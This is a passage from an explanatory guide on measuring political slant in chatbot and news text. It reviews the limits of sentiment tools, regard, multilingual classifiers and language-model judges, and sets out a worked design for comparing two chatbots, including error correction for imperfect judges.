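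When the researchers used invented names that matched each politician's gender, birth year and country, most of the political bias disappeared and accuracy improved slightly. Replacing real names before labelling is therefore a sensible precaution, although it removes context that can affect a sentence's meaning. It also leaves some bias, since women's names still scored slightly higher than men's, and Russian and non-Western names scored lower. In *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), swapping gendered words other than names sometimes changed a language model's sentiment label, while adding a nationality, as in "Indian dress", did not.

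Names can affect judgements of stance too. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote on motions from three countries' parliaments and changed only the party named as each motion's proposer. GPT-4o-mini became notably more likely to oppose a motion when it was attributed to a right-wing party. Measuring stance instead of tone therefore doesn't remove the problem if a language model is the judge.

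### Regard

Even a tool that ignored names could miss how a text portrays a group. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, introduced a measure called regard to capture this. It rates whether a text would make readers think well or badly of a group, while sentiment rates the tone of the whole text. In two of the paper's examples, the measures disagree ("XYZ" stands for a member of any group):

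| Sentence | Sentiment | Regard |
|---|---|---|
| "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone." | Negative | Positive |
| "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy." | Positive | Negative |

Regard is also broader than target-level sentiment. The sentence "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" expresses no attitude toward XYZ, and two popular sentiment tools scored it as neutral. Its regard is negative because most people look down on the occupation.

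Sheng and colleagues had older language models complete prompts such as "The woman was known for" and "The woman worked as". Three people rated each completion for sentiment and regard, with the group's name hidden. The table shows rank correlations for the two kinds of prompt:

| Comparison | Respect ("was known for") | Occupation ("worked as") |
|---|---|---|
| Human sentiment and human regard | 0.95 | 0.70 |
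| VADER and human sentiment | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| VADER and human regard | 0.69 | 0.54 |

People's sentiment and regard ratings matched closely when the text described someone's reputation, but less closely when it described a job. For both kinds of prompt, VADER's scores matched people's regard ratings less well than their sentiment ratings. These correlations may overstate how well VADER works on ordinary text, because the researchers selected only completions that VADER had scored as positive or negative. That excluded sentences like the one about the pimp, which VADER scores as neutral.

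A small gap in sentiment is weak evidence that a model treats groups alike. In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), language models summarized résumés under names associated with different races and genders. The groups' average scores differed by less than 0.01 on VADER's scale from −1 to +1, yet the wording changed slightly but systematically with the name. VADER can't show whether those changes made any group look less capable.

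A classifier can measure regard automatically, but it needs its own validation. The one Sheng and colleagues trained was about 79 percent accurate on a test set of only 30 sentences. A low regard score also doesn't prove unfairness, since an accurate report of someone's crime will make readers think badly of that person.

### Translated word lists

Researchers can score another language by translating an English lexicon, but the ratings may not suit the translated words. "Right" can mean correct, an entitlement or the political right, and another language may use a different word for each. The translated list may include only one of those words, with the rating that English speakers gave to the ambiguous "right". Even an exact translation may seem more or less pleasant to speakers of the other language than the English word does to English speakers.

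A program will also miss many words because their form changes. Arabic, for instance, writes "and" and "the" as part of the following word, so a program that looks for exact matches will miss words that are on its list. Suppose a program recognizes 80 percent of the charged words in English but only 50 percent in Arabic. If the charged words in an article should add up to −10, the English version will score about −8 and a faithful Arabic translation about −5. The Arabic text will look calmer, and any gap between supporting and opposing answers will look smaller.

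Rules for combining words may also fail. VADER checks for negation only in the words before an emotional word, but Urdu usually puts the negation after it, as in "this good not is". A translated word list that kept VADER's rule would score that sentence as praise.

Translating the answers into English and scoring the translations avoids these problems, but the score then also depends on the translator. If the translator translates a harsh word as a mild one, the answer will seem milder than it was.

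### Classifiers in unfamiliar languages

A multilingual classifier needs no translation, but it may score unfamiliar text as more negative. Barriere and Cifuentes tested this by machine-translating their tweets into Basque and Maori, which they treated as unknown to the classifier. They then measured each tweet's perplexity, which is how unexpected the text is to the language model inside the classifier:

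| Correlation of perplexity with | English | Basque | Maori |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative label | −0.11 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Neutral label | 0.19 | −0.20 | −0.36 |

In Basque and Maori, the more unexpected a tweet was, the more likely the classifier was to call it negative instead of neutral. English had the opposite pattern. Poor machine translation may have contributed, since it can make text stranger and harsher. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a chatbot that writes awkwardly in a language with little training data will be more likely to have its text scored as negative.

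For some languages, researchers can't easily check how accurate the tools are. Hoxha and Qirici (2026), in *From Entity Mentions to Tone*, found no widely used sentiment tool for Albanian, so they had Gemma 4, an open Google model, label news articles. Its labels matched those from the GDELT Project's automated system for 59 percent of the articles with one prompt and 62 percent with a stricter one. The two tools therefore disagreed on about four in ten articles, and at least one label must be wrong for each of those. Without human labels, we can't tell which tool made more of the errors.

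### Is the difference in the model or the tool?

*Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* has this problem in all five of its languages. The researchers acknowledge that their sentiment and name-finding tools, which were trained mainly on English, may miss local expressions. Annotators checked that a sample of the headlines used correct language and made sense, but that doesn't show whether the classifier judged their tone correctly.

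The same problem affects the study's finding that models shift toward more authoritarian positions in Pakistani languages than in English. A classifier labeled whether each answer agreed with a political statement, and the researchers multiplied the classifier's confidence by 10 for strong agreement or 5 for ordinary agreement. If it labeled an answer as strong agreement with 90 percent confidence in English and 60 percent in Sindhi, the same answer would score 9 in English and 6 in Sindhi before the researchers sorted the scores into categories. The statements also differed, because the researchers adapted the Pakistani-language versions to local culture but kept the original wording in English.

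In *Generative AI*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Ibrahim (2025) put ten questions to six language models in English and Arabic and scored the answers with Amazon's sentiment service. The service often scored English answers as more positive or mixed, and Arabic ones as closer to neutral. Bilingual speakers who were surveyed reported similar patterns for the three questions on uncontroversial topics, but their judgements differed from the service's scores on the seven sensitive ones.

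The thesis covers only ten questions, so it can't show how often this happens, but one of its examples shows how a neutral tone can mislead. When Ibrahim asked ChatGPT whether the expulsion of Palestinians in 1948 was fair, it called fairness subjective and presented both sides' views in English, but concluded in Arabic that the displacement was unjust. A bilingual reader can see this difference in stance without a tone score. A finding that Arabic answers are neutral in tone therefore doesn't show that they take no side.

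Researchers can check whether a difference in tone between languages comes from the tool by scoring texts that already have careful human translations. Suppose a chatbot's answers average +0.10 in English and −0.06 in Urdu, a gap of 0.16. A set of news articles on the same topics averages +0.05 in English and −0.10 in Urdu, a gap of 0.15, even though the content is the same in both languages. Almost all of the chatbot's gap would then come from the tool, unless the translators had changed the tone.

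The tool's bias toward particular people can also vary by language. Elbouanani and colleagues compared translations of the same sentences and found stronger political bias in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. A study that used one of these models to label a chatbot's answers could therefore find a larger partisan gap in English than in Arabic even if the answers were equivalent. A later section explains how to correct for these unequal errors.

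## Do the scores match human judgements of slant, and do language model judges do better?

Ibrahim's bilingual readers disagreed with Amazon's sentiment service on sensitive topics, where researchers studying slant most need a reliable score. Larger tests have compared tools with trained human coders on news, but most measure agreement on tone, which is easier to judge than slant.

### Tone in economic news

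In *What's the Tone?*, Boukes, van de Velde and colleagues (2020) tested five general-purpose tools on Dutch economic news from 2015. They expected the economy to be an easy subject, because people mostly agree on which economic news is good or bad. Twenty-two student assistants coded the tone toward the economy in 4,640 headlines and 1,426 full articles.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. By convention, a content analysis needs at least 0.80, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. The human coders reached 0.80 with each other on headlines and 0.69 on articles. The table shows how well the tools matched them, along with a list of 65 words that Boukes and a colleague had made for economic news in an earlier study:

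| Tool | Alpha, headlines | Alpha, articles | Correlation, single articles | Correlation, weekly averages of articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Polyglot | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| SentiStrength | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| DANEW | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| Pattern | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| List of 65 words | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Average of the first four | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

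None of the tools came close to the minimum. The five general tools labelled 44 to 48 percent of the headlines correctly. As a crude comparison, the researchers tried a method that checked only for the word "recession". It labelled all but six headlines neutral and was right 43 percent of the time, because 43 percent of the headlines were neutral.

The cut-offs may be part of the problem. Boukes and colleagues counted a score as neutral if it was within half a standard deviation of the tool's average, and other cut-offs would have given somewhat different labels. But the correlations for single articles are also low, and they don't depend on cut-offs. Another reason is that the coders judged what an article implied about the economy, while the tools scored every word in it. For example, an article about a growing economy might spend several paragraphs on a factory that closed.

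The 65-word list did about as well on full articles as Polyglot, which covers the 100,000 most frequent words in a language. A large lexicon matches more charged words, but many of them are unrelated to the question. The short list did badly on headlines because few headlines contained any of its words.

The tools also disagreed with one another. For full articles, the alphas between pairs of the five general tools ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, so two researchers using different tools could reach different conclusions about the same articles. Chan, Bajjalieh and colleagues (2021) computed 37 dictionary-based scores for one collection of news and found that the statistical significance of the results depended on which score they used.

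*The Validity of Sentiment Analysis* (2021) also used Dutch economic headlines but, unlike *What's the Tone?*, tested classifiers trained on labelled examples. Trained coders and crowdworkers were the most accurate. Machine learning, especially deep learning, came next and did much better than the dictionaries, none of which came close to acceptable validity.

*The advantages of lexicon-based sentiment analysis in an age of machine learning* (van der Veen and Bleich, 2024) defends word lists, reporting strong results on benchmarks from several fields with a method that averages a number of general-purpose lexicons. Averaging also raised the best alpha on the Dutch headlines from 0.25 to 0.30, but on full articles LIWC alone did slightly better than the average. Averaging reduces errors that differ between lexicons but keeps any they all share, such as ignoring sarcasm or scoring "death" as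 negative.

### What weekly averages can hide

Most of the correlations rose when Boukes and colleagues compared weekly averages instead of single articles. This is encouraging for studies of language models, which usually compare averages over many outputs. But the correlations are imprecise because they rest on only 22 weeks, and LIWC's 0.59 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. The correlation for DANEW, a list of word ratings by Dutch speakers, went from weakly positive to weakly negative.

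Averaging over a week works because the same newspapers write in much the same way from one week to the next, so a tool's errors in scoring their style stay much the same and leave the ups and downs intact. Two language models can have quite different styles, so the tool's errors may not cancel out when they are compared. The weekly figures also show only that a tool can track good and bad news about the economy, not that it can distinguish a fair report of a bad week from an unfair one.

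### When a classifier calls most articles neutral

A trained classifier can fail by labelling too many articles neutral. Fooladi and Bottino (2026), in *Beyond Sentiment*, ran a RoBERTa sentiment classifier on 50 political articles from 17 international outlets, and it labelled 70 percent of them neutral, a result they call "neutral collapse". They compared the classifier with a platform that uses a language model to rate an article's sensationalism, emotional appeal, framing, and the direction and strength of its political bias.

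A classifier that labels a large share of articles neutral isn't necessarily wrong, since a political article can have a neutral tone and still be slanted. In that case the classifier is right about tone, but the researchers wanted to measure slant. The platform's output is more detailed, but that doesn't show it is more accurate. To find out which method was right, people would have to label the same articles separately for tone and slant.

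Some of the lost information is easy to recover from the classifier's probabilities. The classifier gave the negative label a probability above 0.30 in 8 of the 35 articles labelled neutral (23 percent). A researcher who keeps only the labels treats these articles the same as ones where that probability was 0.02.

*What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) compared a similar classifier, RoBERTa, with human labels on a different kind of text, app reviews. Two coders read a sample of the reviews and independently labelled 279 of them. RoBERTa's positive labels were correct 95 percent of the time and its negative labels 90 percent of the time. But its F1 scores for these labels, 0.83 and 0.81, imply that it found only about three-quarters of the reviews in each group. For neutral reviews its F1 score was 0.54, and it used that label more often than the coders did.

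If the same happens with news, the classifier will detect strong language and miss mild language. A comparison of two models would then understate any difference that comes from many slightly negative sentences.

### Do readers notice tone or balance?

A perfect measure of tone would still be a poor measure of slant if readers judged slant by something else. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested this by varying tone and balance separately. They took one news article about American emergency managers who no longer counted on help from FEMA, the federal disaster agency, and had language models rewrite it in a neutral or an extremely emotional tone, with one perspective or two.

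The researchers recruited 180 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and gave each of them one of the four versions. Another 45 people read the original article. Everyone rated the article from 1 to 7 for how biased it seemed and for how far its arguments favoured one side:

| Version | Perceived bias | Perceived imbalance of arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.00 | 5.33 |
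| Neutral tone, balanced | 4.80 | 5.27 |
| Extreme tone, balanced | 5.36 | 5.53 |
| Neutral tone, one-sided | 5.02 | 5.42 |
| Extreme tone, one-sided | 5.16 | 5.38 |

Averaged over the two kinds of framing, extreme tone raised perceived bias from 4.91 to 5.26. One-sidedness hardly changed it, with the one-sided versions averaging 5.09 and the balanced ones 5.08. More surprisingly, the one-sided and balanced versions also had the same average rating for imbalance, 5.40.

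The evidence that tone matters is weak. The researchers later told participants that an AI had rewritten the article, showed them the original and collected a second round of ratings. With both rounds included, perceived bias differed between the conditions at p = 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, but no two conditions differed significantly after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

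*When AI Rewrites the News* is inconsistent about whether framing or sentiment has more influence on perceived bias. Its introduction says framing does, while its discussion calls sentiment the "strongest lever". The ratings fit the discussion's claim better, but they don't establish it.

The finding about balance is doubtful for a different reason. As a check on the rewritten articles, the researchers classified each sentence as pro, neutral or con and calculated the entropy of the labels:

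*H* = −Σ *p*(label) × log₂ *p*(label)

Here *p*(label) is the share of sentences with that label. The balanced versions scored 1.40 and 1.37, and the one-sided versions scored 1.30 and 1.22. An article with only two of the three labels can score at most 1, so the classifier must have assigned all three labels in each one-sided article. Either some of the opposing view remained after the rewriting or the classifier made mistakes. If the opposing view remained, participants had little one-sidedness to notice.

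Entropy is also an imperfect measure of balance. An article with only pro sentences scores 0, but so does one with only neutral sentences. An article that is half pro and half neutral gets the same score as one that is half pro and half con.

Some participants seem not to have read closely. The researchers discarded 115 of the 225 sets of written answers because they were copied, off-topic, apparently written by AI or otherwise unusable, but they kept everyone's numerical ratings. Even the original article scored 5.00 for bias and 5.38 for trustworthiness. Readers may have found it both rather biased and rather trustworthy, but people who click a fairly high number every time would produce the same result. Inattentive answers would make any real effect of balance harder to see.

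Tone had a clearer effect on feelings. On a scale from 1 to 5, disgust averaged 2.62 among readers of the original and 3.36 among readers of each emotional version, and these differences remained significant after the correction. A tone score may therefore be better at predicting how an article makes people feel than whether they find it biased. But the experiment used one article on a fairly uncontroversial subject, so the effects may not carry over to topics like abortion or immigration.

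### How an omission escapes the score

One article that Khatiwada and colleagues considered but didn't use, about a travel ban and an attack, shows how much an omission can matter. The reviewers noticed that a rewritten version no longer mentioned that the attacker was Egyptian, and Egypt was not on the list of banned countries. The omission makes the attack look like a good reason for the ban, while a reader who knew the attacker's nationality might ask what the ban would have prevented.

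The missing fact has no emotional charge. Suppose the original contains the invented sentence "The man was Egyptian, and Egypt is not on the list." A polarity lexicon has no score for any of these words, so deleting the sentence doesn't change the article's total. If the tool divides by the number of words, deleting it makes a negative article score slightly more negative, but deleting a neutral sentence about the weather would have the same effect.

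Omitting emotional material changes the score, sometimes in a misleading direction. An article might defend a policy in calm language and then quote critics who call the policy cruel. Removing the quotes makes the article one-sided but also removes its most negative words. If the original scored −0.3 and the shortened version scores 0, a researcher who treats zero as neutral will conclude that the shortened version is fairer.

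People can miss omissions too, since the text doesn't show what was left out. Each participant first read only one version, without the original. They then saw the original and rated how much the rewriting had changed the meaning or tone. The neutral one-sided version got the lowest average rating, 4.35, and the neutral balanced version the highest, 4.64. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but nothing in these ratings suggests that readers noticed the missing perspective when the tone was neutral.

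The arousal metric agreed with human judgements on 80 percent of pairs, but the people judging saw two summaries of the same event side by side, which makes it easier to notice that one leaves something out. People who rate a single text are likely to miss the same omissions that a tone score fails to reflect, so their ratings can agree with the score even when both are wrong. To judge an omission, both people and programs need information about what else the text could have included.

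### Language models as judges of slant

A language model can in principle use such knowledge. It has learned about many political disputes from its training data, and a researcher can ask it directly whether a text is slanted. But it may still base its answer on tone.

Chatterjee (2026) examined this in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, using 9,830 articles that experts at AllSides had labelled left, centre or right. Two language models and a version of one of them with extra training for the task labelled the same articles. Chatterjee then estimated how strongly each set of labels depended on the articles' sentiment toward particular topics.

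The clearest case was Donald Trump. The table compares an article that is fairly negative toward him (at the 25th percentile) with one that is fairly positive (at the 75th). A shift of 1 would move the label by a whole category, such as from centre to right. The F1 scores show how well each model's labels matched the experts':

| Who labelled the articles | Shift to the right | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
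| AllSides experts | 0.135 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini with extra training | 0.158 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.255 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.316 | 54.6 |

The experts' labels and those of all three models shifted in the same direction, which supports the idea that tone toward a partisan target is related to slant. Sentiment had a significant effect on all four sets of labels for six topics, including both parties and healthcare. But in the Trump comparison, the labels from the two models without extra training shifted about twice as much as the experts' did, and Chatterjee puts the exaggeration at two to three times overall. If a chatbot's coverage of Trump became warmer, these two models would report a larger move to the right than the experts would.

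The ratio is approximate because the experts' shift has a 95 percent confidence interval from just below zero to 0.270. Llama 3.3 also supplied the sentiment scores for the whole analysis, so those scores and its ideology labels may share errors, which would inflate its result. Shared errors can't explain GPT-4o-mini's result in the same way, because its labels and the sentiment scores came from different models.

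Chatterjee calls the effects causal, but nobody rewrote the articles to change their sentiment. An article that is positive about Trump probably also includes different facts and quotes different people, and the judges may have responded to those. The results also held only for partisan topics. For the three most common topics (elections, politics and presidential elections), sentiment had no significant effect on any judge's labels. For defence and security, more positive sentiment moved Llama's labels to the left and the other judges' labels to the right.

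Judges can also disagree about the basic ranking. *Large Language Models' Detection of Political Orientation in Newspapers* (2024) had four models place articles from 40 newspapers on a chart with a political and an economic axis. No two models produced the same distribution, and none reproduced the newspapers' known alignments. Three of them, ChatGPT-4 and two versions of Gemini Pro, gave more than 100 articles the same position, which suggests that they often gave a default answer. All four models are now old, and current ones may do better, but a researcher can't assume that two judges' scores measure the same thing.

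### Checking a judge against people

Asking for stance toward a specific statement gives the judge a narrower task. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models 4,600 social media posts by politicians from 23 countries. For each post, a model answered five multiple-choice questions about whether it supported the politician's position. It also wrote a direct reply and a comment to accompany a quotation of the post. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, then classified each reply or comment as supporting the position, opposing it, neutral or uncertain.

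Human reviewers found the judge right on 31 of 35 direct replies (89 percent) and 28 of 35 comments (80 percent). With so few cases, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 74 to 95 percent for replies and 64 to 90 percent for comments. The reviewers saw the judge's label before deciding whether it was correct. People tend to accept a plausible answer already in front of them, so the reviewers might have agreed with the judge less often if they had labelled the texts from scratch.

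Errors of this size matter even when they are the same for every group. Suppose a judge has to choose between support and opposition and gets 20 percent of the cases wrong in each direction. If a model really supports 60 percent of one party's posts and 30 percent of another's, the judge will report:

- First party: 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 56 percent
- Second party: 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 38 percent

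The real gap is 30 points, but the measured gap is only 18. If the judge makes more mistakes on one party's posts than on the other's, the measured gap can shrink further, grow or reverse.

Osman and colleagues asked about each post in several ways because a model's apparent stance can change with the wording of the question. The five multiple-choice questions asked separately about alignment, favourability, compatibility, agreement and support. They accepted an answer only if at least four of the five questions produced it and none gave the opposite answer, then compared it with the stance in the reply and the comment. They dropped a post from the main analysis if a model supported it in one format and opposed it in another, or if no two formats gave the same result.

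The filter makes the remaining results more stable, but it also removes posts on which a model did not take a consistent position. If those posts come disproportionately from one party, the remaining posts will not represent that party's views well. The filter also doesn't catch consistent errors by the judge, Gemma. Gemma labelled both the replies and the comments, so a mistake it makes every time will look like agreement between the two formats.

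### BIPOLAR, where the tested model is the judge

In *BIPOLAR*, the model under test provides the sentiment scores itself. The researchers wrote mirrored statements about Russia and Ukraine in 15 categories of events, each with positive and negative versions. The model reads one statement at a time and returns a number from 0 for negative to 100 for positive. For each category, the bias is:

bias = average score for Ukraine − average score for Russia

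If a model gave 80 to "Ukraine calls for peace" and 70 to "Russia calls for peace", the difference would be +10. All five models tested, which are now old, scored Ukraine higher on average for both positive and negative events. The gap was smallest for Llama 3 and varied a lot between categories. For some events, the models scored Russia higher.

These scores show how a model rates a sentence about each country, not how it would write one. A model could score "Russia calls for peace" lower than the same sentence about another country because it rates the call as insincere, yet describe both countries' proposals in the same words when a user asks for a summary. A model could also give both countries equal scores and still leave out one country's arguments.

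The prompt's wording adds to the uncertainty, because it refers first to "the sentiment of the entire text" and then to the sentiment score of "the event". An invasion is a terrible event even if the sentence reporting it is neutral, so one model may score the text and another the event. Most of the scores were also multiples of 5, though the models weren't told to use them, which suggests that the scores are rough impressions rather than fine measurements.

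The method is better suited to checking a judge. If a researcher wanted one of these models to label a chatbot's coverage of the war, a gap of ten points on matched statements would suggest that the labels favour one country. *BIPOLAR* cannot separate the judge's bias from the writer's, because they are the same model. Models tend to prefer their own text, so Khatiwada and colleagues avoided one version of this problem by having Claude and Gemini check articles written by ChatGPT and Grok.

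### Comparing headlines with two extremes

An anchor-based score doesn't require a sentiment tool or a judge's verdict. In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) adapted the method Bang and colleagues used for policy debates. They gave four models the text and voting record of draft resolutions that the UN Security Council had failed to adopt. Each model wrote ten neutral headlines per draft. It also wrote supportive and critical headlines about each of the five permanent members as anchors.

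As in the earlier study, the score depends on how similar in meaning the neutral headlines are to the closest supportive and critical anchors. If the average similarity is 0.62 for the supportive anchors and 0.70 for the critical ones, the neutral headlines lean toward criticism of that country. Choi and colleagues found that the models leaned toward criticism of China and Russia and toward support for the United States, Britain and France. The differences were consistent, but smaller for headlines than in some of their other tests.

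This score can pick up the choice of facts, which a tone score often can't. A headline that mentions a country's objections will resemble the critical anchors even if it contains no unpleasant words. But the score can also make an accurate headline look slanted. When a draft fails because Russia vetoed it, "Russia Vetoes Security Council Resolution" is a fair summary, but it will probably be closer to headlines that stress Russia's opposition. A country that vetoes more drafts will then seem to be treated worse.

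The anchors can also affect the result. Each model writes its own, so a model that tends to avoid praising Russia may write bland supportive headlines about it. Neutral headlines may match these anchors well because they are bland too, which would hide some of the model's tendency to avoid praise.

In another of the team's tests, the model votes on a failed draft as the representative of one country, and the researchers compare its choice with the country's real vote. If Britain voted against a draft and the model, acting as Britain, votes in favour, anyone can check the error. Headlines have no such record to compare them with, so a human reader must still decide whether a lean toward one set of anchors is unfair.

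## How should a comparison be designed so that its scores can be trusted?

A good comparison plans for human judgement from the start, because a person ultimately has to judge fairness. Suppose a newspaper wants to know which of two chatbots presents rent control (a legal limit on rents) more favourably to users who ask about it without taking a side. Before collecting any answers, the newspaper chooses as its index the share of each chatbot's answers that present rent control favourably.

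### Prompts that don't supply the slant

Both models should get the same prompts, or a difference in their answers could come from a difference in the prompts. Most of the newspaper's prompts are neutral, like the users it is interested in. It also writes matched pairs of prompts, one asking for the case for rent control and the other for the case against it, in otherwise identical words. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to test 11 models, with a grading method from Anthropic in which a judge model reads both answers and decides whether one side got more help. The judge rated 14.5 percent of the pairs as uneven. The newspaper should report results from its matched pairs separately, because those prompts dictate a side.

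A comparison also needs many wordings of each prompt. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) combined 3,916 templates extracted from real requests, such as "write a blog about", with neutral, positive and negative versions of 212 issues to produce 2.49 million prompts. But the phrase used to name an issue has to fit every template, and it can itself be slanted.

*Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compares templated prompts with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote using real prompts as examples. GPT 5.4 mini answered both kinds, and three judge models rated its answers from −2 to +2, with 0 as neutral. The table shows average ratings for neutral prompts. Negative ratings mean a lean toward urgent climate action or more open immigration, and positive ratings on the war mean a lean toward Ukraine.

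| Topic | Task | Templated prompts | Model-written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Giving information | −1.63 | −0.39 |
| Climate change | Writing a text | −1.56 | −0.06 |
| War in Ukraine | Giving information | +0.79 | +0.06 |
| War in Ukraine | Writing a text | +1.36 | +0.02 |
| Immigration | Giving information | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Immigration | Writing a text | −0.46 | 0.00 |

Across the 18 combinations of topic and task, the answers averaged 0.48 points from neutral with templated prompts and 0.07 with model-written ones. Climate change and the war in Ukraine accounted for 85 percent of the total difference. Chalkidis attributes the difference to phrases inserted into the templates, such as "The climate change and the appropriate policy response", which implies that a response is needed.

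The study shows that prompt construction can change the result. It doesn't prove that the scores closer to zero are more accurate, because nobody knows the model's true lean and Chalkidis didn't check the judges against human ratings. Separate evidence suggests that the model-written prompts are more realistic than the templated ones, because people ranked the model-written prompts about as likely as real prompts to have come from a user and ranked the templated ones lower.

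A leading prompt can skew the comparison even when both models receive it, because one may follow the lead more readily. The newspaper should use real prompts where it has enough of them and model-written ones elsewhere, and ask people on both sides of the debate whether each prompt sounds neutral. If the gap between models A and B appears with only one kind of prompt, the newspaper should report that.

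### Repeated answers and refusals

A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. *BiAxisBias* (2026) asked models whether they agreed with various statements. On average, the answer changed at least once in 10.5 percent of cases when the question was worded in three equivalent ways, and in 6.25 percent when an identical prompt was run three times. Chance therefore accounted for much of the apparent effect of wording.

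Studies that collect one answer per prompt can't separate the effect of the prompt's wording from randomness in the model's answers. Amayuelas and colleagues found that 88 percent of the variation in their neutral scores was among answers from the same model on the same topic in the same language. They attribute this to wording because the result was the same at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. But they estimate that the prompts explain at most 45.3 percent of this variation.

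The temperature test is also weaker than it seems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that lowering the temperature can turn random variation into differences between prompts. For example, a model that says yes to one prompt 60 percent of the time and to another 40 percent of the time may, at temperature 0, always say yes to the first and no to the second.

The newspaper therefore keeps the normal temperature and gives each model 200 neutral prompts, three times each, for 600 answers per model. Asking 600 different prompts once each would give a more precise average, but it wouldn't show how much of the variation is due to chance.

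Some answers will be refusals, which need their own category. Suppose model B refuses 60 of its 600 requests and presents rent control favourably in 270 of the other 540 answers. Its favourable share is 50 percent if the newspaper excludes refusals and 45 percent if it counts them as not favourable. If B had answered all 60 favourably, the share would have been 55 percent. The newspaper should report the refusal rate and the range from 45 to 55 percent, and repeat the comparison using only prompts that both models answered.

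Refusals can also favour one side. In the study by Amayuelas and colleagues, models refused to argue against a position 2.86 times as often as they refused to argue for one, though three of the 11 models accounted for most of these refusals. Refusals can distort measures of consistency too, since a model that always refuses never changes its answer. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) therefore treats the variation in such cases as undefined instead of zero.

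### Two instruments and a control topic

The newspaper mainly uses a judge model to classify whether each answer presents rent control favourably, without the model being told who wrote the answer. The judge's instructions name rent control as the target because an answer's tone can differ from its stance.

Another judge might score the same answers differently. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven language models scored the same texts on several qualities. On average, only 34.4 percent of the variation in scores came from differences between the texts. For sentiment the share was much higher, at 74 percent, but about a quarter of the variation still came from the choice of judge and how each judge scored particular texts.

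A second judge model may share the first one's mistakes, so the newspaper also uses a different kind of tool, a classifier that scores tone. One model may simply have a more cheerful style, which a control topic can reveal. The newspaper asks both models about something with similar vocabulary but no political dispute, such as recording meter readings when a tenant moves in. Suppose the average tone scores are:

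| | Rent control | Meter readings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Model A is more positive than the other model about rent control, but the gap is no larger than it is for meter readings, so Model A's general style could explain all of it. This reasoning assumes that style affects the score equally on both topics. If the judge model and the tone classifier give different results, the report should include both, and checking them against the hand-coded answers can show which tool made more mistakes.

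### A false gap of ten points

Negation, moral words and group names can all cause a tool to make more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's. Two numbers describe the judge's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of truly favourable answers that it labels favourable, and specificity is the share of the other answers that it correctly labels as not favourable. Suppose both models are equally favourable to rent control, but the judge has a lower specificity for model B:

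| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of favourable answers | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Specificity | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Correctly labelled favourable, as a share of all answers | 45% | 45% |
| Wrongly labelled favourable, as a share of all answers | 5% | 15% |
| Measured share of favourable answers | 50% | 60% |

The judge reports a gap of ten points that doesn't exist. In general, the measured share *p* is:

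*p* = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

true share = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For model A this is (0.5 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.4 / 0.8 = 50 percent. For model B it is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6, also 50 percent.

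Collecting more answers doesn't remove the gap, because the judge keeps making the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates. With 100 independent answers per model, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about −4 to 24 points, which includes the true value of zero. With 10,000, it narrows to between 8.6 and 11.4 points and no longer includes zero.

To use the correction, the newspaper has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a separate sample of hand-coded answers for each model. If it pooled the two samples, it would find a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The corrected shares would be 43 percent for A and 57 percent for B, so the correction would widen the false gap from 10 points to 14.

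Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with biology questions that had an answer key. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction using one set of checked answers for both models put it 33 points behind. With a separate set for each model, the same formula gave a gap close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. The interval was so wide because the judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, which made the formula divide by a number close to zero.

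### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

The newspaper picks one of the three answers to each neutral prompt at random and has people code it, which gives 200 hand-coded answers per model. The coders work independently, without seeing the judge's label or the model's name.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses these answers to estimate the judge's average error and subtracts it from the average of all the machine labels:

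estimate = average machine label, all answers − average of (machine label − human label), hand-coded answers

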